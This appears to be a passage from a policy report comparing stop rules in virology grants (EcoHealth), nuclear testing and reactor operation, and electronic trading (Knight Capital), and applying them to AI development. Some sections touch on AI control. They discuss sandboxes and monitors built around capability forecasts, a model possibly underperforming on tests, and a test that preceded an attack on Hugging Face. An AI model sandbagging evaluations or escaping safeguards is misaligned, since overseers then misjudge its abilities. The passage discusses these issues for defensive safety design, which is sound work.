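The rule had four parts: a reference strain, a numerical margin, an immediate stop and a duty to report. The margin was one *log*, a factor of ten. Two logs would be a factor of 100. To apply the rule, a laboratory measures how much of each virus is present and calculates

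difference in logs = log₁₀ (modified virus ÷ parent strain)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent strain reaches 200,000 units, which sets the limit at 2 million. If a modified virus reaches 1.5 million, 7.5 times the parent's level (0.88 logs higher), work may continue. If it reaches 3 million, 15 times the parent's level (1.18 logs higher), work must stop.

A relative limit like this is useful when nobody knows how much growth would be dangerous. Researchers put the modified virus and its parent strain through the same test under the same conditions, so an error that inflates both measurements equally doesn't affect the comparison.

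NIAID did not keep the wording constant, however.

| Date | What set off the rule | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | A modified virus grew more than one log better than its parent | Stop all experiments with these viruses and send NIAID the data |
| 2018, for the grant's fifth year | A virus grew more than one log better than "wild-type strains" | Notify NIAID immediately; further research might need a review |
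| June 2020, in a different EcoHealth grant | Specific outcomes listed in the award | Stop all experiments and notify NIAID |

The Inspector General's account of the 2018 version mentions no automatic stop. It also became less clear which strain to use for comparison. The virus later in dispute combined parts of two natural bat coronaviruses, WIV1 and SHC014, so "wild-type strains" could mean either or both, and comparing the virus with WIV1 might give a different result than comparing it with SHC014.

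### From the late report to debarment

The grant's fifth year ended on 31 May 2019, and EcoHealth owed NIH a progress report by the end of September. It started a draft in NIH's online system in July 2019, but the Inspector General found no evidence that it had submitted the report then. HHS policy required NIH staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days. They first did so on 23 July 2021, when NIH's deputy director for outside research wrote to EcoHealth (Lauer 2021). EcoHealth submitted the report 11 days later, so a reminder in autumn 2019 might have revealed the result almost two years earlier.

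In the reported experiment, mice infected with the combined virus became sicker than mice infected with WIV1. NIH staff saw evidence that the virus had passed the one-log limit. In its October letter, NIH wrote that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away" and gave EcoHealth five days to submit all unpublished data from the grant.

EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, objected to what he called NIH's "misinterpretations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Peter Daszak denies EcoHealth violated NIH rules*. EcoHealth argued that it had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report, which PolitiFact dates to April 2018, and that the fifth-year report contained only a follow-up analysis. EcoHealth also denied that the experiment showed the kind of "enhanced virus growth" the rule covered.

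The timing argument is awkward for both sides. If EcoHealth is right, NIH had the data for three and a half years before complaining, and renewed the grant in June 2018 during that time. But the 2016 terms would then still have been in force in April 2018, and they required EcoHealth to stop work as well as to report. NIH could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment.

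To check the result, NIH asked in November 2021 for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth replied that it had no copies, because the Wuhan institute had created and kept them. In a letter on 6 January 2022, NIH (2022) pointed out that its right of access also covered the institute's records. This right was of little practical use by then, because the institute had stopped cooperating with EcoHealth's monitoring after the COVID-19 outbreak.

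In its 2023 audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General faulted both NIH and EcoHealth. It agreed with NIH that describing a result in a progress report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had ever explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify the agency. The auditors did not judge whether the virus had passed the limit. In a statement reported by Fox News, EcoHealth still disputed the claims about the late report and the virus's growth.

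NIH resumed funding EcoHealth in 2022, with a first payment of $653,392 that year, according to a letter from Senator Ernst's office (2022). HHS did not suspend EcoHealth from federal funding until May 2024, 31 months after the October 2021 letter, when it also referred EcoHealth for debarment, a formal exclusion from federal awards. The department's reasons, quoted in a letter from Senator Ernst's office (2024), included EcoHealth's failure to monitor virus growth adequately and to tell NIH that the viruses appeared to have passed the limit. HHS later debarred EcoHealth.

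### Why the number did not settle the dispute

"One log" is less exact than it sounds, because a laboratory can measure growth in several ways. It can count copies of a virus's genetic material or only the virus particles still able to infect cells. It must also choose which tissue to sample and when. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory measures both viruses twice.

| Comparison | Parent strain | Modified virus | Ratio | Over the limit? |
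|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the infection | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Late in the infection | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.5 | No |
| Average on the log scale | 44,700 | 387,000 | 8.7 | No |

A researcher who wants to continue can defend the second or third row, and a regulator can defend the first, without either of them misstating any data. If the grant had specified "at any time point", the first row would have decided the matter. EcoHealth's proposal also did not specify how it would evaluate the viruses' ability to cause disease, according to *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), sent to NIH from the House of Representatives.

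People also changed what the rule measured when they restated it. NIH's October letter described sicker mice and then cited a limit on growth, although a virus can cause worse disease without growing more. The House Oversight Committee (2021), writing to the Department of Justice, first correctly described the limit as growth "1,000 percent that of the original virus". Later in the letter, it described the limit as a virus "1,000 percent more virulent" than its progenitor, which changes ten times to eleven and growth to harm.

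Measurement error adds to the difficulty. If an experiment with a few animals can estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.3 logs, a virus whose true advantage is 1.3 logs will measure below 1, and so not trigger the rule, about 16 per cent of the time. A lower threshold for reporting would help. If the laboratory had to report anything above 0.5 logs and stop above 1, the chance that the funder would hear nothing about that virus would fall to about 0.4 per cent. The funder would receive more reports of harmless results, but reading a report is much less disruptive than stopping an experiment.

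The grant should also have defined "immediately" with a number. A deadline of, say, two days from the first measurement over the limit would have ruled out EcoHealth's argument about annual reports.

The biggest weakness was that NIH could learn of a breach only from the people who would lose by reporting it. The Wuhan institute made the measurements, EcoHealth monitored the institute, and NIH, which had no direct relationship with the institute, monitored EcoHealth. A failure at any of these steps kept NIH uninformed. Better wording would have made a breach easier to prove afterwards, but NIH would still have relied on others to send the data. A funder could ask for the raw growth figures from every experiment, whatever the result, and calculate the growth ratio itself. Missing figures would then be a warning, whereas under the EcoHealth rule NIH couldn't tell whether silence meant there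 had been no breach or that nobody had reported one.

### What US policy now requires after an unexpected result

A 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research combined earlier US rules and relied mainly on lists of agents. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research that could be *dangerous gain-of-function research* and called for a replacement policy. Agencies paused 40 projects that year, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

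The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Research that might lead to such an outcome can receive money only after an independent body has reviewed it and recommended funding.

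Under the policy, if research may at any point meet the definition of the banned kind, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funder, the institution's review group and its designated contact within 24 hours, whether or not the independent body reviewed the project beforehand. If a project that nobody had flagged turns out to have only the potential for a dangerous outcome, the researcher should halt it, analyse the risks and benefits with the review group, and inform the funder. The policy sets no deadline for informing the funder in this second case.

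Twenty-four hours is a clear improvement on "immediately". But the new definition has no reference strain and no margin, so a researcher has to judge whether a change is large enough to matter to society. There is a good reason to define it broadly, since a limit on growth alone would miss a virus that spread more easily without growing faster. But two honest researchers may classify the same result differently. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, is less confident. Huxiu quotes him as saying that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice.

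A funder could keep the general definition and add numerical limits to individual grants. For a project like EcoHealth's, the terms might name the parent strain, specify what to measure and when, and require the grantee to report any result over the limit within 24 hours.

The new system still depends on researchers reporting themselves. Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology, approves of much of the policy and notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it puts responsibility "squarely" on the lead researcher. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not of the dangerous kind. Those audits could catch a bad forecast, but they might not catch a surprising result that follows an honest one. For projects that the independent body has reviewed, the institution must check at least once a year that researchers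 are following the approved plan, which is slow compared with a 24-hour rule.

Penalties are heavier than before. A researcher or institution that fails to "recognize and report" an unexpected dangerous result can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false certifications may expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Such penalties encourage researchers to report what they find, but also discourage them from taking measurements that might oblige them to stop. Requiring specific measurements in the grant would prevent researchers from choosing to skip them.

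The policy is much less specific about what happens after a halt. If the independent body has already reviewed the project, the funder and the institution decide whether to adjust the safety plan or seek another review. Research that meets the definition of banned work cannot continue with federal money. The policy does not specify whether the laboratory should keep or destroy an organism it has already made, although destroying it would remove both a hazard and the best evidence of what happened.

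Much of this was not yet in operation in late 2026. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept the affected projects paused until the agency had issued detailed guidance and the independent body existed. The policy gave funders 120 days, until 17 November, to issue the guidance, although its introduction allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the July policy as current in a newsletter published on 17 November. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance since.

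### Choosing the parent and the scale

An AI laboratory could adopt a rule like EcoHealth's, with a named checkpoint in place of the parent strain and a score on a fixed evaluation in place of viral growth. The laboratory would have to decide which ancestor counts as the parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on its main coding test rose from 20 to 50 per cent over many generations. Suppose a rule stopped the run whenever an agent beat its immediate parent by more than 10 points. If the gain had come in six steps of 5 points, the rule would never have stopped the run. A rule that compared each agent with the starting agent would have stopped it at the third step.

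A fixed ancestor has the opposite fault, because planned progress will eventually exceed any margin. Developers then have to choose a new reference, and if the old one lapses automatically, they lose the protection against gradual change. It is better to require a named person to approve each new reference after fresh safety tests.

The choice of scale needs as much care. A tenfold margin makes sense for a virus count, which can rise far above its starting value. On a test scored out of 100, a model whose parent scores 60 cannot even double the parent's score. The margin could apply to failures instead. If the parent fails 40 per cent of tasks, a tenfold improvement means failing 4 per cent, or scoring 96. A child model that scored 74 would fall well short of that limit, even if it beat the developers' forecast by six times their usual forecasting error. A laboratory worried about surprises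 therefore also needs a limit based on predicted values, as nuclear operators use.

AI developers have one advantage over NIH, because a second team can load exact copies of the parent and the child and repeat the comparison in an afternoon, without waiting for notebooks from another institution. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access, and they still depend largely on developers to report on themselves.

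## Nuclear engineering: the Castle Bravo test and the rule for reactors that depart from prediction

EcoHealth's grant compared a modified virus with its parent strain. Nuclear operators compare a reactor with a forecast of how it should behave, and if the gap is too large they have a week to explain it or shut down. Much also depended on the forecast for an earlier weapons test, Castle Bravo, in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield equal to 5 or 6 million tons of TNT (published histories give both figures). The actual yield was 15 million tons, 2.5 to 3 times the forecast.

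Bravo is relevant because one ingredient did far more than anyone expected. Much of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, the common form of the metal, which the designers assumed would contribute nothing. It took part in the reaction and raised the yield. The comparison is otherwise loose, because nobody can halt or isolate an explosion. Officials could only decide how to help the people in the path of the fallout and whether to go ahead with the next test. The reactor rule is a closer match because it is a rule for stopping that applies even if nothing has gone wrong.

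### Who received the fallout

Radioactive debris, much of it powdered coral, fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. By the time US forces evacuated the islanders three days later, the islanders had received enough radiation to cause illness. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru* ("Lucky Dragon No. 5"), which was outside the area the United States had closed to ships. All 23 crew members developed acute radiation syndrome, and the chief radioman, Kuboyama Aikichi, died that September. Thirty-seven people on two US Navy ships developed small skin burns.

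### Why the precautions failed together

As a precaution, the organisers had moved people out of the expected danger areas, set up a large weather group to predict where the wind would carry fallout, and given radiation badges to those most likely to need them. But the size of a danger area depends on the size of the explosion, so the error in the yield forecast also affected the safety plans. The wind also spread the debris over a much larger area than expected, so a correct yield forecast might not have protected everyone.

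Precautions that depend on the same forecast give much less protection than their number suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has three safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that they fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the forecast is badly wrong, and that all three safeguards fail if it is. The chance of complete failure becomes

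0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1 per cent

which is about 50 times higher. A fourth safeguard designed around the same forecast would barely reduce it. This applies equally to an AI developer who chooses a sandbox, a monitor and a time limit for a model of the expected ability. At least one safeguard has to work whatever the model can do, such as a test machine with no network connection at all.

Bravo also shows that a surprise does not have to be large to do serious harm. The bomb exceeded its forecast by far less than the tenfold margin in EcoHealth's grant. The safe margin depends on what lies just outside the area people have planned for.

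### The decision to continue

The United States continued the test series, exploding the next bomb, Romeo, 26 days after Bravo and four more by 14 May. Before continuing, the organisers greatly enlarged the exclusion zone, to an area that histories of the tests usually put at about 570,000 square miles, more than twice the size of Texas.

They also relaxed the limit on radiation dose, which was 3.9 roentgens per person for the whole operation. Bravo's fallout had brought some personnel close to that limit and taken others past it. The organisers needed these people to finish the series, so they issued waivers that allowed up to 7.8 roentgens, and a few people exceeded even that. A limit gives little protection if the people who want to continue can raise it once it is reached.

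The larger zone seems to have helped, since an official summary of radiation doses found that only Bravo caused significant *unexpected* exposures. But continuing the tests added to the contamination. *Analysis of radiation exposure for Naval personnel at Operation Castle*, which reconstructs doses on sixteen ships and the islands where personnel lived, identifies Bravo and Romeo as the main sources of contamination on most of them.

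The forecasts remained unreliable. Romeo yielded 11 million tons, well above its original forecast, and the third bomb, Koon, fell far short of its own. Enlarging the zone was sensible because it reduced the harm to bystanders from a large error without anyone having to predict the next yield correctly. But the organisers still could not forecast yields well, and an AI developer who restarts a model in a stronger sandbox may likewise be unable to predict how it will behave.

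### The limit on core reactivity

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model operating rules for each main type of reactor. The volume for Westinghouse reactors, NUREG-1431, sets a limit on *core reactivity*, which describes whether the chain reaction in the fuel is growing or dying away.

In a chain reaction, an atom splits and releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The number *k* is the average number of new splits that each split causes. If k is 1, the reaction is steady. If k is above 1 the reaction grows, and if it is below 1 the reaction dies away. Reactivity expresses the distance from steady running:

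reactivity = (k − 1) ÷ k

The NRC text requires measured core reactivity to stay "within ± 1% Δk/k of predicted values". This means the measured and predicted reactivity may differ by up to 0.01, not by 1 per cent of the predicted value. A reactor running steadily has a reactivity of zero, so a margin of 1 per cent of that value would leave no room for error.

Every steadily running reactor has a reactivity of zero, so operators look for the gap between prediction and measurement in the amount of boron the reactor needs. Boron absorbs neutrons. Operators dissolve it in the cooling water to hold k at 1 and adjust the concentration as the fuel burns. Before each fuel cycle, engineers calculate how much boron the reactor should need at each stage. If it needs more, the core is more reactive than they predicted.

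Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers' model predicts 900 parts of boron per million (ppm) for a certain day, and that the operators measure 940. With that much boron, the model gives a k of 0.996, so the predicted reactivity is

(0.996 − 1) ÷ 0.996 ≈ −0.4 per cent

According to the model, the reaction should be dying away. In fact it is steady, with a reactivity of zero, so the core is 0.4 points more reactive than predicted. This is inside the limit. If the operators measure 1,030 ppm, the model gives a k of 0.987:

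(0.987 − 1) ÷ 0.987 ≈ −1.3 per cent

The gap is now 1.3 points, and the operators have to act, although the reactor is running as steadily as before.

### How long operators have

The current edition of the model rules is Revision 5, from September 2021. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, an index of the versions in use, also lists a copy that includes generic changes approved since then. Plants adapt the model rules for their own licences, and NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) encourages them to follow the rules as far as is practical.

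Revision 5 sets these times, among others:

| Situation | Required response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity is more than one point from the prediction | Re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis, decide whether the core is acceptable, and set any restrictions | 7 days |
| The operators do not complete this in time | Shut the reactor down | 6 hours |
| An operating reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as the one on coolant pressure | Get back within the limit and shut down | 1 hour |
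| The plant breaks an operating limit for which the rules give no response | Start to act within 1 hour and shut down | 7 hours |

The first and third rows differ deliberately. Exceeding a safety limit may damage the reactor, so the operators must shut it down within the hour. A wrong prediction means only that they understand the core less well than they thought, so they may keep the reactor running while they investigate, but not indefinitely. The last row covers unforeseen situations, for which the default is to shut down.

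Operators make the first comparison after refuelling, before they return the reactor to full operation. Once it has run for the equivalent of 60 days at full power, they normally repeat the comparison every 31 such days, and the rules allow them to stretch an interval by a quarter. If a gap opened just after a check on a reactor at full power, the longest wait before shutdown would therefore be

31 × 1.25 + 7 + 0.25 = 46 days

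That interval works for a reactor because the core changes slowly as its fuel burns, and operators have other instruments that would reveal a sudden problem. It would be far too long for an AI system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, would have produced more than 250 new agents in 46 days. An AI developer should choose the interval based on how fast the component changes.

Even a seven-day deadline might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Under a rule like this one, OpenAI's responders would have had until 4 July, a week before the breach, to explain the messages they found on 27 June or stop the test. The rule would also have had to cover the restart on 7 July.

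NRC also treats a missed check as a breach of the limit, which removes the ambiguity that NIH faced when EcoHealth reported nothing. But it makes a substantial exception for operators who discover that they have missed a check. They may take another 24 hours to do it, or another full interval if that is longer, as long as they reasonably expect the reactor to pass. If they take more than 24 hours, they must assess the risk.

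### A wrong prediction as a fault

The NRC's *Changes related to Section 3.1.2, Core Reactivity* (2015) explains the reasoning behind the same limit for the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse reactor. A gap between measured and predicted reactivity may come from a flaw in the design analysis, an error in the calculations or an abnormal condition in the core, and operators cannot tell which until they investigate. The agency used "engineering judgment" to set the limit at 1 per cent, which is larger than the gap it expects in normal operation.

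The gap matters because engineers use the same predictions to work out whether the reactor will survive an accident, just as the safeguards at Bravo depended on the forecast. One such prediction is the *shutdown margin*, which is how far below steady running the reactor will go when the operators shut it down. Suppose the model predicts that shutting down will bring reactivity to −2 per cent. If the core is 1.3 percentage points more reactive than predicted, and the same error applies after shutdown, the true figure will be −0.7 per cent. The reactor will still shut down, but with only about a third of the margin the operators expected.

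If the investigation shows that conditions in the core when the operators took the boron sample did not match those in the calculation, they correct for the difference and show that the core is behaving normally. If they find a physical change in the core, they have to evaluate it and correct it if they can. If the calculation was wrong, they have to improve it. They may then adjust the predicted boron curve to match the measurements and continue operating the reactor, provided they have concluded that the core is acceptable.

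AI developers could easily neglect the last of these repairs. Once they confirm that a model really did much better than forecast, they may feel that they have finished investigating. But the forecasting method has failed, and they may have used it to choose safeguards for other models. They should find out why it failed and recheck the method's forecasts for those models.

The NRC justifies the seven days by the low probability of a serious accident in that time. This is reasonable but incomplete. Many accidents begin with something unrelated to the core, such as a broken pipe, so a wrong prediction about the core does not make them more likely. But it may make them worse, and the operators do not know by how much until they finish their analysis.

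### Why a good reading also counts

The limit applies whether the core is more or less reactive than predicted, although either can look like good news. A more reactive core may produce more energy from its fuel, and a less reactive one seems easier to shut down. If the operators in the example measured 770 ppm instead of the predicted 900, the model would give a k of about 1.013. The real core would be 1.3 points less reactive than predicted, and the operators would have the same seven days.

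The operators have to investigate because they do not know what is keeping reactivity below the predicted level. If it is an absorber that nobody accounted for, it may burn away, and reactivity will then rise in a way the model does not predict. The operators cannot count the lower reactivity as extra safety until they know its cause and whether it will last.

Developers should likewise investigate an AI model that scores far below its forecast. The test may be broken, or the model may not be attempting the task properly. Either way, the developers do not know what the model can do, and the low score could lead them to give it weaker safeguards than it needs. A stop rule that covers only high scores would miss these cases.

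### When operators may change the prediction

A rule based on predictions is weaker the more freely the predictions can be changed. The NRC lets operators adjust the predicted values to match the measurements until the reactor has run for the equivalent of 60 days at full power after each refuelling. This is reasonable because adjusting to the early measurements corrects small errors in the model, which makes later changes easier to see.

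But the adjustment can hide part of a gap. Suppose the core starts 0.6 points more reactive than predicted and the operators adjust the prediction to match. If the gap then grows by 0.7 points, they will record 0.7 and stay within the limit, even though the core is 1.3 points from the original prediction. The NRC partly guards against this by allowing the adjustment only if the measurement and the prediction already agree reasonably well. An AI developer who updates a forecast after seeing early checkpoints should keep the original and compare later results with both.

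The AP1000 limit once referred to "normalized" (adjusted) predictions. The agency removed the word in 2015 because it could have implied that the limit did not apply to unadjusted predictions.

### Could an AI laboratory use such a narrow limit?

The reactor limit works because the predictions are good. A one-point gap corresponds to roughly 100 ppm of boron, and the NRC considers errors in measuring boron unlikely to cause a false alarm of that size. Engineers have checked their computer codes against test data and the records of operating plants. They also test the predictions before a reactor returns to service. For pressurised water reactors, ISO (2022), the international standards body, requires a programme of physics tests, which the reactor passes only if the results agree with the predictions.

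AI developers' forecasts of what a model will be able to do are much looser. Suppose the errors in a laboratory's forecasts of test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier calculation of surprise. This is how different limits would work if the laboratory ran 200 evaluations on each checkpoint and nothing unusual was happening:

| Limit in either direction | Share of results outside it | False alarms |
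|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 80% | About 160 per checkpoint |
| 8 points | 4.6% | About 9 per checkpoint |
| 12 points | 0.27% | About 1 every 2 checkpoints |
| 16 points | 0.006% | About 1 every 80 checkpoints |

A one-point limit would stop nearly every checkpoint for no reason. A 16-point limit would rarely raise a false alarm, but a model could gain 15 points unexpectedly without anyone having to look into it. Large errors may also be more common in practice than a bell curve implies.

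The reactor rule partly solves this problem because it first requires an explanation. A laboratory could require a written explanation within a day for any gap above 8 points and an immediate stop above 16. Writing nine explanations per checkpoint would be tedious but manageable, and many would involve little more than rerunning a test. The laboratory could also set a much narrower limit for gaps in the model's text-prediction accuracy, where a gap might reveal faulty training data.

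Better records would allow narrower limits. If a laboratory writes down a forecast before every evaluation and records the error afterwards, it will learn how far to trust its method for models similar to those it has already built. It will learn less about a model that is larger or trained in a new way. Such a model is more like Bravo, which tested the first American bomb of its design to use that fuel, than like a reactor that operators have refuelled many times. The physicists' forecast for Bravo was badly wrong because it left out a reaction they did not know would matter. For a new kind of model, developers should therefore choose a sandbox that allows for a much larger forecast error than usual.

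## Electronic trading: Knight Capital's 45 minutes without a working stop procedure

Reactor operators can take seven days to explain a wrong prediction because a core changes slowly, but a trading firm may have only seconds. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made unintended trades for 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, described the events in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

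The Knight Capital case fits this report's subject only loosely, because the faulty component did far more than anyone intended without performing any better. The case is still useful for studying how to respond to such a system. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

### Old code on one server out of eight

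Knight's router, SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm's trading system, which Knight called *parent* orders. The router split them into *child* orders, depending on how many shares were available, and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. Such a router must stop sending child orders once the parent order is filled, for example when a customer wants 1,000 shares and the child orders have already bought 1,000.

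An old function in the router, Power Peg, used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop when the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The function could still run, but it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody reviewed the installation, and no written procedure required a review.

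On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

### What each minute cost

The SEC's order gives these totals:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Parent orders that the faulty code processed | 212 |
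| Executions (completed trades) | Over 4 million |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Stocks affected | 154 |
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
| Loss | More than $460 million |

Each parent order led to almost 19,000 trades on average. In its press release, the SEC (2013) gave the 4 million as a count of orders sent, but the legal document counts completed trades. The average loss was

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

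or about $170,000 a second. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, which is about 70 seconds' worth.

The SEC gives no minute-by-minute figures, so the average does not show how the loss built up. Knight realised the loss on the positions it was left with. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its trading had helped to move prices, so other investors gained or lost as well. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume.

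The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, the Associated Press reported in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival firm, Getco, helped rescue Knight and merged with it the following year.

### The unread emails and the failed repair

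The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when orders meant for early trading caused an internal system to start sending automated emails to a group of Knight staff. The 97 emails mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, investigated their alert of 27 June 2026 before letting the test continue.

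When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to an unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. With no incident procedure to follow, Knight relied mainly on its technology staff to find the problem on the live system.

One attempted repair made matters worse: staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. They may have suspected it because it was the latest change, which would have been a reasonable guess. But Power Peg was still on those servers and incoming orders still carried the flag, so more parent orders now started the old code.

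Restoring an earlier version is safe only if the conditions it ran under are also restored. Power Peg was harmless as long as no order activated it. Similarly, an AI developer who restores an old checkpoint but keeps newer tools, permissions or instructions may create an untested combination.

The SEC does not give the time of the failed repair, but an invented example shows how much it could have mattered. Suppose the fault spread from one server to all eight after 30 minutes, and that each affected server lost money at the same rate. The total would be

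30 × 1 + 15 × 8 = 150 server-minutes

at about $3.1 million each. The first 30 minutes would have cost $92 million and the last 15 would have cost $368 million.

### Why stopping first would have cost less

If staff diagnose a fault before they stop trading, the losses continue for as long as the diagnosis takes, which nobody knows beforehand. Stopping first limits further losses to the cost of the interruption.

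Suppose, again with an invented figure, that disconnecting the router costs $1 million an hour in lost business. If Knight had disconnected it after five minutes and left it off for the other 40, the cost at the average rate would have been

5 × $10.2 million + (40 ÷ 60) × $1 million ≈ $52 million

instead of $460 million. If there had been no fault, the same 40-minute stop would have cost less than $0.7 million. Stopping is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1 in 600. Staff who saw a large position that they could not explain had much stronger grounds than that.

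Stopping would have made diagnosis safer too. Staff could still have examined the code and the emails, and they could have tried removing the new code on a disconnected server, where the mistake would have lost no money.

The main difficulty was that staff did not know which system to stop. If a procedure had let them disconnect only the faulty one, they would still have had to identify it first. They needed authority to disconnect everything and then reconnect the systems one at a time. That would have cost more than stopping the router alone, which handled only about a tenth of Knight's trading. But even if a full stop cost $10 million an hour, it would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault was above about 1 in 60.

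Stopping can also do harm in trading. A firm that disconnects still holds whatever it has already bought, and if those shares were half of a hedged trade, it needs to sell something else to cover the risk. A stop procedure should therefore name the few activities that may continue and who may approve them. Knight had not settled when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on this.

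### Limits that did not block anything

Knight did have controls, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The fault was in the router, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving it with those entering |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, such as the 212 |
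| A $2 million limit on the account where the trades collected | Nothing connected the limit to the sending of orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

If the unwanted positions grew evenly to their final total of $6.65 billion, they would have passed a $2 million limit in less than a second and a $200 million limit in about 81 seconds. If losses were proportional to positions, blocking further orders at $200 million would have held the loss to about $14 million. Almost any limit that blocked further orders would have prevented most of the damage. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

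An earlier accident could have led Knight to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews were also too narrow, mostly listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. In the SEC's press release, Daniel Hawke, head of its market abuse unit, said firms should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

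### The US market access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010, and Knight had been subject to it since July 2011. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm as a whole over a capital limit set in advance
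- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates

These controls apply before a trade and don't depend on anyone knowing why the orders are wrong. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of them and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The statement Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

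The eCFR (2026), the government's continuously updated edition of the federal code, still listed the rule on 8 July 2026. The rule does not mention a kill switch. It imposes a general duty to manage the risks of market access, and the SEC concluded that this duty requires guidance on disconnecting.

*Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 oversight report by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes how firms currently apply the rule. Firms may use *hard blocks*, which reject an order, and *soft blocks*, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA advises firms to make staff record why they released an order and to have a supervisor review the reasons. It still finds that some firms set unreasonable limits or exclude certain types of order from their checks.

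FINRA has also found that some firms have no adequate policy for changing limits during the day. Staff at these firms can raise a limit just as they reach it, as the organisers did with the radiation limit after Castle Bravo. FINRA recommends that firms require approval for temporary increases and restore the original limit afterwards.

### The EU's kill function

EU law requires algorithmic trading firms to have a way to stop as well as limits. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), as it stood at the end of 2020, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Firms asked whether they needed a single button covering every type of asset and client. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), answered by describing the required result, that a firm can cancel its outstanding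 orders at once in an emergency.

Cancelling orders would have done little unless Knight also stopped the router. The damage came from trades that were already complete, and the router would have replaced any cancelled order with new ones. A kill function also depends on somebody deciding to use it, and Knight's staff had no procedure for making that decision. An automatic capital limit would probably have helped more, with the kill function as a backup for problems that do not reach the limit.

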